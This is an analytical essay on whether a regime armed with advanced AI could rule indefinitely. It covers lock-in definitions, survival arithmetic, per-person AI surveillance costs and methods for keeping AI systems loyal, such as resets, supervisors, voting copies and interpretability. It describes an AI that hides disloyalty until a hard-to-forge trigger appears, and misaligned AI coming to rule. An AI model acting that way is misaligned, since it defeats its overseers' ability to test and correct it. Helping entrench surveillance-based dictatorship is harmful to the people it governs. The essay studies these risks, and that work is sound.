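# Can a government with superintelligent AI keep power permanently?

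## The question and what "permanent" would require

Political scientists have long asked why some autocracies, governments in which power is highly concentrated, last for generations while others collapse within a few years. The prospect of much more capable AI raises the further question of whether a ruler or government with superintelligent AI could suppress internal opposition indefinitely. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. It would still be limited by physical law, so it could not run without electricity or read a letter that nobody has opened or scanned.

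80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, lists "stable totalitarianism" among its emerging world problems, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. No past totalitarian regime has lasted nearly that long. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family had ruled North Korea for 76 years when the organisation made its comparison.

### Rulers, regimes and goals

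"Keeping power" can mean that a ruler stays in office, that a regime survives its rulers, or that a set of goals stays in force after everyone who chose them has died. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

A regime is the group that rules a state, together with the rules by which it holds and passes on power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, use a definition of this kind to track 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Egypt's regime survived the assassination of Anwar Sadat, because Hosni Mubarak, an officer from his inner circle, took over and the same group went on ruling by the same rules. Iran's regime ended when the Shah fell in 1979, although the country stayed autocratic. Only about 45% of leadership changes in postwar autocracies also ended the regime. Counting every dictator's fall as the end of a regime therefore underestimates how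 stable autocracies are, by about half on the estimate of Geddes and her colleagues.

A regime can also stay in power while its goals change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Gradual change of this kind in a person, an institution or an AI system is called value drift. AI could instead keep a ruler's goals in force after he is gone. 80,000 Hours describes a case with no precedent, in which an AI with full control of a state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity resources goes on pursuing a dictator's aims long after his death. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, treats the persistence of values as much more important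 than the persistence of any particular person or regime. That priority is reasonable for someone thinking about the next million years, but people who want to be rid of the dictatorship they live under have more reason to care about whether the regime lasts.

### How autocracies hold on

According to Gerschewski's *The three pillars of stability* (2013), an autocracy can fall to a popular uprising, an organised opposition, or a split within the elite. Rulers have fairly few tools against these dangers.

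Repression is the use or threat of physical force against people inside the country, to punish them and deter others. It includes jailing opposition leaders and breaking up mass demonstrations, as well as milder measures such as surveillance, petty harassment and denying people jobs or university places. Gerschewski calls it one of the main supports of autocracy but thinks it is too costly to keep a regime stable in the long run without other supports.

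Ruling groups buy the support of generals, business leaders and other people who could damage them, which political scientists call co-optation. They usually do this through patronage and corruption. Parliaments, parties and elections can also co-opt potential rivals by giving them a position inside the system, even where these institutions decide little.

Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, find that dictatorships built on mass repression have largely given way to ones that manipulate what people know. The ruler uses propaganda to persuade the public that he is competent, and he censors or buys off the informed minority who know he isn't. The fear that remains also deprives the ruler of one of the ordinary ways to find out what citizens think. Gerschewski notes that opinion surveys in autocracies suffer from preference falsification, in which people profess loyalty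 in public while opposing the regime in private.

Succession is dangerous for a ruler whether or not he names an heir. Without an heir, elites have little reason to stay loyal, since he cannot reward them after his death, but an appointed heir has the means and the motive to seize power before the ruler dies. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, argue that European monarchies reduced this danger through primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, which produced a successor who could wait to inherit. Modern autocrats mostly lack that option, and OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) reports that most choose not to groom a successor.

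In *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski pairs each threat to a ruler with a tool for countering it. Rulers try to legitimise themselves to the masses, repress the opposition and co-opt rivals within the elite. All three have so far needed a great many people to carry out. The effect of AI on a regime depends heavily on whether that remains true.

### An adviser or an automated state

A government could limit AI to an advisory role, in which it forecasts unrest, drafts policy, writes propaganda and identifies likely plotters, while human officials make the decisions and human police make the arrests. Or it could run an automated state, in which AI systems do the policing, soldiering and administration.

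Forethought's 2023 report distinguishes two kinds of internal rebellion. In the first, essential supporters such as the army launch a coup or allow one they could have stopped. In the second, the rebellion succeeds even though the regime's supporters resist throughout. An automated state whose AI systems are loyal avoids the first kind, because it has no human supporters whose defection could bring it down. AI that only advises the ruler doesn't remove that danger, because it may identify a wavering general, but the ruler must then find another armed man to arrest him. The outcome of the second kind depends on how lopsided the balance of power is.

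"Loyal" here means aligned, a technical term for an AI system that reliably pursues the goals its controller intends. Under the definition in Forethought's 2023 report, an aligned system must be competent at achieving the goal, and its failures must be honest mistakes, never actions aimed at defeating the goal. The term implies no moral approval, and an AI aligned with a tyrant is the dangerous case for this question. According to the report, nobody had yet solved the alignment problem, but a version good enough for this purpose could probably be solved with enough time and investment. If people built ever more capable AI without solving it, the report argues, misaligned AI would be more likely to end up ruling than any human government.

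The adviser and the automated state also rest on different premises, which people who argue about "AI dictatorship" often confuse. An adviser can make a regime permanent only if superhuman advice greatly improves the ruler's control while the same humans carry out the orders. An automated state depends more on having many loyal AI systems than on how intelligent they are. The Forethought report assumes AI of roughly human level and says that superintelligence does not seem important to its argument. Evidence that extra intelligence adds little to a ruler's control would therefore count heavily against the adviser version and much less against the automated one. Real governments could remain between the two for a long time, for example by combining automated surveillance with human soldiers.

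### What counts as locked in

The usual term for this is lock-in, which means that an important feature of society, here who rules and for what ends, becomes very likely to last for a very long time. Writers define lock-in differently, and whether a dictator's rule counts depends on the definition.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", one of which is a dystopia with civilisation intact. His test for lock-in, as Forethought quotes it, is that key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Forethought's 2023 report instead defines lock-in in terms of probability. A feature locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial chance.

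Ord's test is whether change is almost impossible, and it gives no verdict until someone specifies whose options count. Suppose a dictator who has stopped ageing and commands a loyal machine army could call a free election tomorrow but never will. Change is almost impossible for his subjects but not for him. Forethought rejects the test for this reason and points to a harder case, AI systems designed to dislike certain changes. It is unclear whether such a system is able to make a change it was built not to want. The probabilistic definition avoids this problem because it only requires that the election almost certainly won't happen. Forethought's 2025 essay likewise counts rulers who could change course but won't as central examples of lock-in.

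The probabilistic definition has two drawbacks. As the 2023 report acknowledges, it puts a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument in the same class as one whose founder made his first guess permanent. It also doesn't require anything to stay the same. If the rise of one superpower determined the course of history, that would count as lock-in even if the superpower's own government kept changing. For a question about regimes, the definition must also require that the same regime remain in power. With that addition it works well, because a regime's survival can be expressed as a probability.

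### The arithmetic of permanence

A regime's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in the next year, given that it has survived so far. If this rate stays constant at $h$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $(1-h)^t$. When $h$ is small, the regime's half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having fallen, is about $0.69/h$ years.

| Hazard rate per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
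|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 35 years | 13% | about 2 in a billion | effectively zero |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 90% | 37% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a government's annual risk of losing power fell from 2% to 0.01%, it could expect to last millennia instead of decades. Its rule would still not be permanent, because under any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of about one in 1.4 million.

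A regime has a positive chance of never ending only if its hazard falls fast enough over time. If $h_t$ is the hazard in year $t$, the chance of lasting forever is the product of all the yearly survival chances, $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)\cdots$. If collapse is not certain in any year, this product is above zero exactly when the sum $h_1+h_2+h_3+\cdots$ is finite. For example, if the hazard is 2% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that, the sum is 0.4 and the regime has about a two-in-three chance of never ending.

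This condition bears on "lock-in escape velocity", an idea in a 2025 Forethought essay. A government entrenches itself for 10 years, uses them to secure 20 more, uses those to secure 40, and so on. The essay concludes that short-term entrenchment could grow into indefinite lock-in. Whether it does depends on the risk at each stage, which the essay doesn't quantify. If every stage carries the same 10% risk, the yearly hazard falls roughly in inverse proportion to the regime's age. The hazards still add up to infinity, so the regime is certain to end eventually, though it would have a 12% chance of surviving twenty stages, which last more than ten million years. If the risk instead halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the sum is finite and the regime has about an 81% chance of never ending.

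Strict permanence is probably out of reach. The 2023 report lists hostile alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources among the limits on even the most stable institution. Any steady risk of collapse, however small, also adds up without limit over time, so the regime would eventually end. People reasonably fear a regime whose risk of collapse falls so low that nobody alive, and none of their descendants for thousands of years, could expect to see it end.

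Suppose an observer is 99% sure that AI would leave a regime's risk of falling at 2% a year, and gives a 1% chance that AI would cut it to 0.01%. The regime then has about a 0.9% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and almost all of that comes from the 1% scenario. The record of past dictatorships is good evidence of what the risk has been, but it bears on the very long run only so far as it is also evidence of whether AI could change the reasons regimes fall.

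### How far off superintelligence is

No AI system in October 2026 is a superintelligence in the sense given here, and forecasters disagree about when AI will reach even the lower bar of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's 2023 report defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. In August 2025, the 2025 essay cited pooled forecasts from the site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, on one definition. Those figures are more than a year old, and the field moves quickly. Estimates of what would follow also differ. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Caplan has given a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within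 a thousand years and last at least another thousand. MacAskill's essay finds it fairly likely that very extensive control over the future will become possible this century, which is a claim about capability rather than about who would use it.

### The two arguments

Those who think a regime could become permanent start from what has ended past regimes: foreign defeat, rebellion, disloyal elites, and the deaths of rulers whose successors had other ideas. They argue that sufficiently capable and loyal AI could remove all of these causes, since it need not age, defect or forget its purpose. The regime's hazard rate, meaning its chance of falling in a given year, would then fall toward zero.

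Their opponents answer that no intelligence could foresee where the next threat will come from, because a society of millions of people is too complex and in places too chaotic (tiny differences grow until they change the outcome). They add that, past some point, further gains in intelligence help a ruler less and less. In their view, a government with superintelligent AI might well outlast its predecessors, but surprises would keep coming and one would eventually bring it down.

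## The theoretical case that a regime could last indefinitely

In a 2023 report for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most detailed argument for permanence. They claim that once AGI exists, a government could preserve its goals without loss and hand every essential job to AI systems that share those goals. It could then keep those systems loyal and watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a revolt. If most of the world's strongest states and economies backed such a government and gave it the means to defend itself, they think it could keep pursuing its goals for millions of years or more.

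### Storing a ruler's goals

A ruler who wants his programme to outlive him has so far had to write it down or trust his heirs. Writing preserves his words but loses most of what he would have said about cases he never considered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible, whose writers recorded too little of their views for anyone now to establish what they would have thought about a dilemma that modern technology created.

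An AI system could preserve far more of a ruler's thinking by questioning him for years about how to apply his principles to borderline cases. After his death, officials could put new cases to the system. If engineers learn to copy a human brain into software (whole-brain emulation), officials could consult a copy of the ruler himself.

The stored mind also has to survive physically. Computers hold data as discrete numbers, so a machine can restore a damaged digit exactly by comparing it with other copies. If random damage affects each copy independently, the chance that it corrupts most of them in the same place falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The same method can protect a long calculation if several machines perform each step and pass the most common answer to the next step. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length,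 so going from a million operations to a trillion roughly doubles it. If the government keeps copies on every continent, no single fire, earthquake or bomb can destroy them all.

This is the best-supported part of the argument, because it relies on mathematics and engineering that people already use. But it only protects data, and the government still needs someone to carry out the stored mind's decisions.

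### Replacing the people who might refuse

The report's answer is to have AI perform every task the government needs to survive, including commanding the army, gathering intelligence, and producing energy and goods. A general strike would then achieve nothing, because the state would no longer need anything from the strikers. Opponents could hurt the government only by attacking it.

All this requires aligned AI, but Finnveden and his colleagues argue that a would-be permanent government faces an easier version of the alignment problem than AI developers do. It needs to align only roughly human-level systems. It can tolerate small differences between the AI's values and its own, since a ruler may well prefer a machine that mostly shares his values to a long line of human successors who share them less. It can also use slow, expensive checks, because it can forbid anyone else to run faster,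 unchecked systems. Only a government that already dominates everyone else has this last advantage, since one still racing its rivals would be under pressure to skip the checks.

In Forethought's 2025 essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI that closely imitates him, and then staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. It would probably be a bad design, however. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of one brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Copies of Stalin would also each want to be in charge. Partly because of the risk of conflict between copies, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect newly designed AI to give a government more control than copied humans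 would.

### Keeping the machines loyal

An AI system can lose its original goals even if its memory is never corrupted. To do its job, it has to learn about a changing world, and learning changes how it thinks. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, not stored separately where learning can't affect them. If AI systems turn out to be similar, experience could shift their goals too. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. For example, after two centuries of splits and mergers, a system told to protect the Party would have to decide what counts as the Party.

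The simplest remedy is to reset the system. For a routine job, the government can reload a well-tested version every day, before the running one has had time to change. For a hard decision, it can start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell the copy only what it needs to know about the case, and ask for a verdict.

But the fresh copy knows nothing about the present, so someone has to brief it, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the verdict. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest starting up many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting the copies help choose what the others are told. If the verdict depends on the order, something has gone wrong. They acknowledge that this would reduce the arbitrariness but might not remove all of it.

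An AI cannot be reset often if its job requires years of accumulated experience, as a research engineer's might. One proposed safeguard is to have copies that have spent much less time on the problem supervise the engineer and approve each new design. These supervisors may not follow every detail, but they should be able to block anything catastrophic. They can also test the engineer's loyalty in simulated crises. If they are at least as capable as the engineer, they should notice any flaw that would let it recognise the simulation.

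Testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves perfectly until it sees a signal that is easy to recognise but almost impossible for a tester to produce, such as the factors of a certain enormous number. The government could supervise the system more closely whenever an unprecedented input arrived, or inspect its internal workings for disloyal intentions. The authors think it more likely than not that a government willing to pay for highly transparent AI could eventually build it.

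The last remedy is a vote. Suppose each copy reaches the wrong verdict with probability $p$, and the copies' errors are independent. With an odd number $n$ of copies, the majority is wrong with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The middle column of the table shows the result when each copy errs 1% of the time. The right-hand column shows the result at the same error rate when a tenth of the errors come from a shared flaw that misleads every copy at once.

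| Copies voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 21 | 1 in 31 quadrillion | 1 in 1,000 |

If copies of an AI vote on a decision and their errors are independent, adding a few more copies makes a wrong verdict almost impossible. But if the copies share a flaw, the error rate cannot fall below the rate at which that flaw causes wrong verdicts, however many copies vote. If the flaw caused a wrong verdict in 0.1% of votes, and the government held one vote a year in which a wrong verdict would destroy it, its hazard rate would stay at 0.1% a year, which gives a half-life of about 690 years.

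Voting can even make matters worse. If an argument against the regime has a 60% chance of persuading any one copy, it has about a 75% chance of persuading a majority of 11 copies and about a 98% chance of persuading a majority of 101.

Copies of one AI system tend to make the same errors because they all come from the same training. Forethought's report claims only that voting removes drift that is "effectively random". According to the report, it is fair to assume that errors are independent when they come from small hardware faults, but not when they come from larger disturbances, such as a meteor that hits the whole computer. A flaw in how every copy reasons is more like the meteor because it affects all the copies at once.

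The government could train several systems differently so that they don't all share the same flaws. But these systems may also end up with slightly different goals, which the authors worry could lead to conflict. They prefer a central interpreter of the government's goals that all the other systems try to obey. The interpreter would consist of several minds, which would settle any disagreement before issuing a ruling.

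A sufficiently frightened government could avoid most of these problems by refusing to change. It could keep its AI systems away from troubling arguments, stop philosophical inquiry, and in the extreme case halt technological progress to prevent unforeseen dilemmas. This might work, but only if no competitor could take advantage of the stagnation.

### Watching everyone else

The final steps assume a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power, can produce as many stably aligned AI agents as it wants, and intends to stay in control for as long as possible. No government has ever met all of these conditions.

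Natural disasters would rarely threaten such an institution. Ord estimates about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that one will wipe out humanity or cause a collapse from which it never recovers. An AI-run state should face a lower risk. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared.

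According to the report, the institution would have to stop human opponents from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space where they could build a rival. It could do this by assigning every person a loyal AI watcher, although in the report's view much less would probably be enough. A serious attempt to overthrow the institution would probably take many suspicious actions, so a watcher could miss several and still catch the plot. The institution could also improve its methods after each mistake it noticed.

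Such a state would have little reason to censor political ideas. The modern dictators Guriev and Treisman describe manipulate public opinion because it can bring them down. If every soldier and official is a loyal machine, most people can think what they like without endangering the government. Exceptions might include an idea that could corrupt the AI systems themselves or instructions for a dangerous technology.

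In his 2025 essay, MacAskill describes an arrangement with even less visible repression. He expects most beings created after AGI to be AIs whose preferences their makers choose, and he thinks parents or governments may be able to choose the preferences of biological children too. A ruler could fill his state with people designed to approve of him. He would not need to spy on them, and the country might not look totalitarian.

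### Why human-level AI would be enough

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AI of roughly human level, partly because people understand it better than superintelligence. Their argument depends on the AI systems being loyal, easy to copy and numerous.

Human-level intelligence is already enough to administer an enormous population. China governs almost a fifth of the world's people with human officials whose loyalty is far from perfect. Even if intelligence above human level brought a ruler diminishing returns, AI would still give his government police who don't take bribes, generals who don't plot, and officials who don't retire.

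Diminishing returns to intelligence could make a dominant institution safer, because a rival who secretly built a smarter AI would gain little from it. If much smarter AI gave its owner a huge advantage, an institution that had frozen its own AI at human level would be in danger from anyone who secretly built something better. The paper raises this problem. A loyal AI monitor might not understand what a far more capable system was doing, so the institution might have to keep its own AI as advanced as any other or ban anything more capable.

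Diminishing returns to intelligence matter more at an earlier stage, when a government is still trying to overtake its rivals by building smarter AI. If the extra intelligence doesn't bring large military and economic gains, the government may never become dominant enough to ban rivals or halt progress.

### What a watcher for every person would cost

The authors estimate the cost of a human-level watcher from the price of computing power. In 2022, renting eight Nvidia A100 AI chips cost about $10 an hour. Together they perform between $10^{15}$ and $10^{16}$ operations a second, which is probably at least as many as a human brain. Nobody knows whether human-level software would run on that amount of hardware, so the figure is only a rough guide.

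At $10 an hour, an AI system that watched one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching all 8 billion people would cost $700 trillion, about seven times what the world economy produced in 2022. The existing supply of chips was also far too small. By one estimate, it could run no more than a few million such systems.

The calculation is only somewhat more favourable at 2026 prices. CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) put an A100 at between $1.07 and $2.33 an hour in April, depending on the grade of the data centre. Digital Citizen reported hourly rates in August approaching $3 for the newer H100 and around $5.50 to $5.80 for the still newer B200. At Nvidia's published peak speeds, an H100 does about three times as much work as an A100, and a B200 about seven times as much, so a watcher would need fewer of the newer chips.

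| Hardware for one watcher | Cost per hour | Cost per person per year | Cost for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, 2022 | $10 | $88,000 | $700 trillion |
| Eight A100s, April 2026 | $8.60 to $18.60 | $75,000 to $163,000 | $600 trillion to $1,300 trillion |
| 2.5 H100s, August 2026 | $7.50 | $66,000 | $530 trillion |
| 1.1 B200s, August 2026 | $6.20 | $54,000 | $430 trillion |

Even the cheapest of these options costs about four times world output. Some customers pay considerably more to rent chips. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices on 1 October to $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At those prices a watcher costs $9 to $11 an hour, about the same as in 2022.

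Finnveden and his colleagues expected computing to get cheaper, since its price had historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the $10 watcher would have cost between $1 and $5 after four years. Demand for AI has kept chip rents higher than those rates would imply. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even six-year-old A100s cost more to rent in autumn 2026 than in January. But rents partly reflect scarcity, and a state that made its own chips might pay much less.

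If world output is rounded to $100 trillion a year, or $12,500 per person, watching everyone would use a tenth of it at 14 cents an hour per watcher, about 1/43 of the price of the cheapest option in the table. To use only a hundredth, the price would have to fall about 430-fold. If prices returned to their historical rate of decline, the 43-fold fall would take 7 to 21 years and the 430-fold fall 11 to 34. Economic growth would shorten the wait, since a world ten times richer could afford a watcher ten times as expensive.

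A government could also cut costs by having simple software handle the routine monitoring and pass 1% of people's activity to a human-level watcher. At August's B200 price, this would cost about $4.3 trillion, plus the cost of the simple software. A single country has fewer people to watch but also a smaller economy, so monitoring would take a smaller share of its economy only if its people were richer than average.

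The cost of monitoring everyone is therefore an obstacle in 2026, but it is a weak argument against permanence. This report is about a society whose AI can do most human work, and such a society would probably be much richer and have far more computing power. Monitoring everyone might then take a small share of its output.

### From ten years to forever

A government could acquire all of this in stages, with each stage keeping it secure long enough to complete the next. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A ruler who is secure for ten years might use them to replace the troops around the capital with loyal machines. That could make him secure for another twenty, long enough to automate the rest of the army and find out which AI systems stay loyal.

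Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a similar process, in which a government could spread the work of becoming stable over centuries, learn from experience how to build more stable AI, and put off deciding exactly which goals to make permanent. They also suggest why even a ruler with modest ambitions might start this process. If AI greatly speeds up social and technological change, one year could bring as much upheaval as many years do now, and leaders might need unprecedented stability just to keep their positions for a normal lifetime. Once they had achieved that, becoming even more stable might take little extra effort.

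In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) adds that entrenchment can become deeper as well as longer-lasting. A group might first secure its own position and only later fix particular laws or values, without anyone having a long-term plan. A society could then pass the point of no return well before anyone had the technology for permanent rule. He thinks it is probably already possible to begin such a process.

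The idea assumes that the people in power keep wanting the same thing. Jacob Watts objected in a reply to MacAskill's post that it seems to hold a government's motives constant while its power grows. MacAskill's post shows how much depends on motives, because he uses the same mechanism to argue for a hopeful outcome. In his example, a leading country pauses AI development for a month to think, then decides it needs longer. Time in power can give a ruler second thoughts as well as better surveillance, but only he or his chosen successors could act on them.

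MacAskill also thinks a regime could last indefinitely without dominating the world. In Forethought's 2025 essay, he argues that a single country could give an AGI the goal of enforcing its constitution and build its army and police to obey that AGI. The country would keep copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check on the systems in use. The arrangement could become permanent if the country later dominated the world, or if it could reliably keep its share of global power. He thinks two rival countries could also bind themselves to a treaty that AI enforced in both, provided each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

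### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and his colleagues consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but they are less certain that AI systems can be aligned and kept aligned. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, though they admit that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

They are most confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid drift by stagnating. A society that lasted a trillion years would have to travel through space and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think such a society is more likely than not to be possible, and they would put the probability at 20% or more.

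The paper's main doubt about whether the regime could withstand hostile humans is cybersecurity. In a highly centralised world, a single attack might cause worldwide damage, whereas a decentralised world would survive it. The problem is worse if the government relies on identical AI systems, because an attack that works on one copy will probably work on them all. A thousand backups protect against bombs, but they don't help if restoring a backup also restores the weakness that the attacker used.

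The largest assumption is that the government has uncontested dominance. The paper doesn't show how a government would achieve this. It argues that dominance would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it, and then considers whether the resulting institution could survive. For an ordinary government surrounded by independent countries, only the part of the argument about internal threats applies. Its own people might become unable to overthrow it, but it could still lose a war.

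In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill writes that he is "not very confident" that events such as the creation of AGI-enforced institutions will occur. He gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years.

### Karnofsky's and Hanson's doubts

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) later listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. He thinks technology could remove most of the things that have kept societies changing, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters, and governments' limited ability to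 monitor people. Competition between societies is the exception, because another government can still attack one that fully controls its own people, and better technology helps the attacker too.

Karnofsky gives several reasons why competition might end anyway. The first country to automate scientific research might gain a lead equivalent to centuries of progress within months. The major powers might divide up space and commit to leaving one another alone. Or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack. Each is possible, but none is a reason to expect competition to end within the lifetime of a particular dictatorship. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" in his thinking on lock-in.

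He also points out that continued competition could make the long-run future fairly predictable. It might steadily favour the most aggressive and hard-working societies until beings that do little except pursue resources filled the galaxy. That would count as lock-in under Forethought's probabilistic definition, even though no particular regime would be safe.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) reviews *What We Owe the Future*, in which MacAskill argued that AI could let those in power lock in their values indefinitely. Hanson replies that immortality doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet it "consistently rots". He also doubts that designers could keep an AI's values in a separate module that its other learning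 wouldn't change.

His examples of firms and nations are weak evidence against the 2023 argument, because those organisations change largely when new people with different aims take over, and the proposed AI state would have no such turnover. Software is a better comparison. It often stops working properly because the systems around it change, and the people who repair it introduce new faults. An AI state would face a similar problem whenever it updated its systems to deal with a changed world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman respond to this kind of worry with resets, supervision and, as a last resort, stagnation, none of which requires a separate values module. But nobody has run an institution this way for even a decade, so these methods are untested over long periods.

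Hanson also objects that MacAskill offers only one scenario in which one power could come to rule everyone. In that scenario, a single AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world combined, which Hanson considers unlikely. The 2023 report is based on a different scenario, in which most of the world's powers agree to create a dominant institution. This requires no sudden leap in AI, but it does require more cooperation than the world has ever achieved. MacAskill's 2025 essay still relies partly on a rapid leap, since he expects an intelligence explosion to turn a small lead into a decisive one, so his disagreement with Hanson on this point is unresolved.

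In his book, MacAskill favours global rules to limit competition and give humanity time to reflect before it makes anything permanent. Hanson thinks any central authority strong enough to enforce such rules would also be able to fix its own values in place, and he accuses MacAskill of ignoring that danger.

### Feasible and likely

Finnveden and his colleagues say their claims are mostly about feasibility. Even if every step of their argument is right, someone would still have to gain dominance, solve alignment before losing control of the AI, and want a system that could never be overturned. They consider it possible that almost nobody would build an institution that its own builders couldn't later change.

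They do offer one general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it can never leave, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. At 0.1% a year, the probability reaches about 63% after a thousand years. Karnofsky similarly argues that societies that reject lock-in keep getting new chances to change their minds, whereas a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to make it permanent. Both arguments assume that the annual chance doesn't fall toward zero, and that a locked-in government would be impossible to remove, which Hanson disputes.

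Countries might also adopt lasting safeguards that keep the chance of a permanent dictatorship very low. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would count that as stability too, and they note that the same methods could protect basic rights or democratic elections from anyone who tried to abolish them. Their argument applies equally to a dictatorship and to a constitution that no dictator can overthrow, so it gives no reason to think either is more likely.

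## Mathematical limits on predicting a society

Many people who doubt that AI could make a regime permanent start by arguing that societies are hard to predict. The most precise version of their argument comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow into large ones.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) wrote *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading. They consider a mind with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson reply that no real mind could have such exact data, and that approximate data about a chaotic system give a useful forecast only for a short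 time. The same limits apply to any AI that a government could build.

### How errors grow

Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a chaotic system with a small error $\delta$. On average the error grows by the same factor in each unit of time, so after a time $t$ it is about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. The number $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow in that system. If $\Delta$ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, the forecast stops being useful when the growing error reaches $\Delta$. Solving for the time gives the predictability horizon:

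$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the horizon very slowly. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same $2.3/\lambda$, even though it is usually harder to achieve than the last. To double the horizon, a forecaster who measures to one part in a hundred would have to measure to one part in ten thousand. A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments and correct mistakes in the model, but $\lambda$ is a property of the system and stays the same unless someone changes the system.

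The weather is the standard example. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate. Forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace, which Heninger and Johnson suspect took exponentially more computing power because each extra day is exponentially harder to predict.

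A forecaster who can no longer predict the details may still know the long-run statistics. For example, we know how many wet days London usually has in a year, even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year. Such statistics might be enough for a ruler. If he knows roughly how many riots to expect each year, he can keep enough police on duty without knowing where the next one will start. However, Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. If a society behaved this way, riots could become ten times as common without the ruler being able to predict the change.

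### Twelve bounces of pinball

In another post for AI Impacts, Heninger calculates the limit for a simplified game of pinball. Three discs, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand at the corners of a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The board is flat, the ball never slows down, and the player tries to launch it so that it bounces between the discs for as long as possible.

Because the disc is curved, two parallel paths for the ball, a tiny distance $d$ apart, meet its surface at slightly different angles. On a disc of radius $R$ the angles differ by at least $d/R$, and the bounce doubles the difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least $2d/R$. After crossing a gap of length $L$ to the next disc, they are at least $2Ld/R$ apart. With $R=2$ cm and $L=5$ cm, that is $5d$, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

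If the error in the ball's starting position is the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, twelve bounces multiply it by $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the next disc in the centre might miss it. The table shows how many bounces a player could predict from less precise starting positions before the error reaches 2 cm.

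| Error in the starting position | Predictable bounces |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 10.4 |
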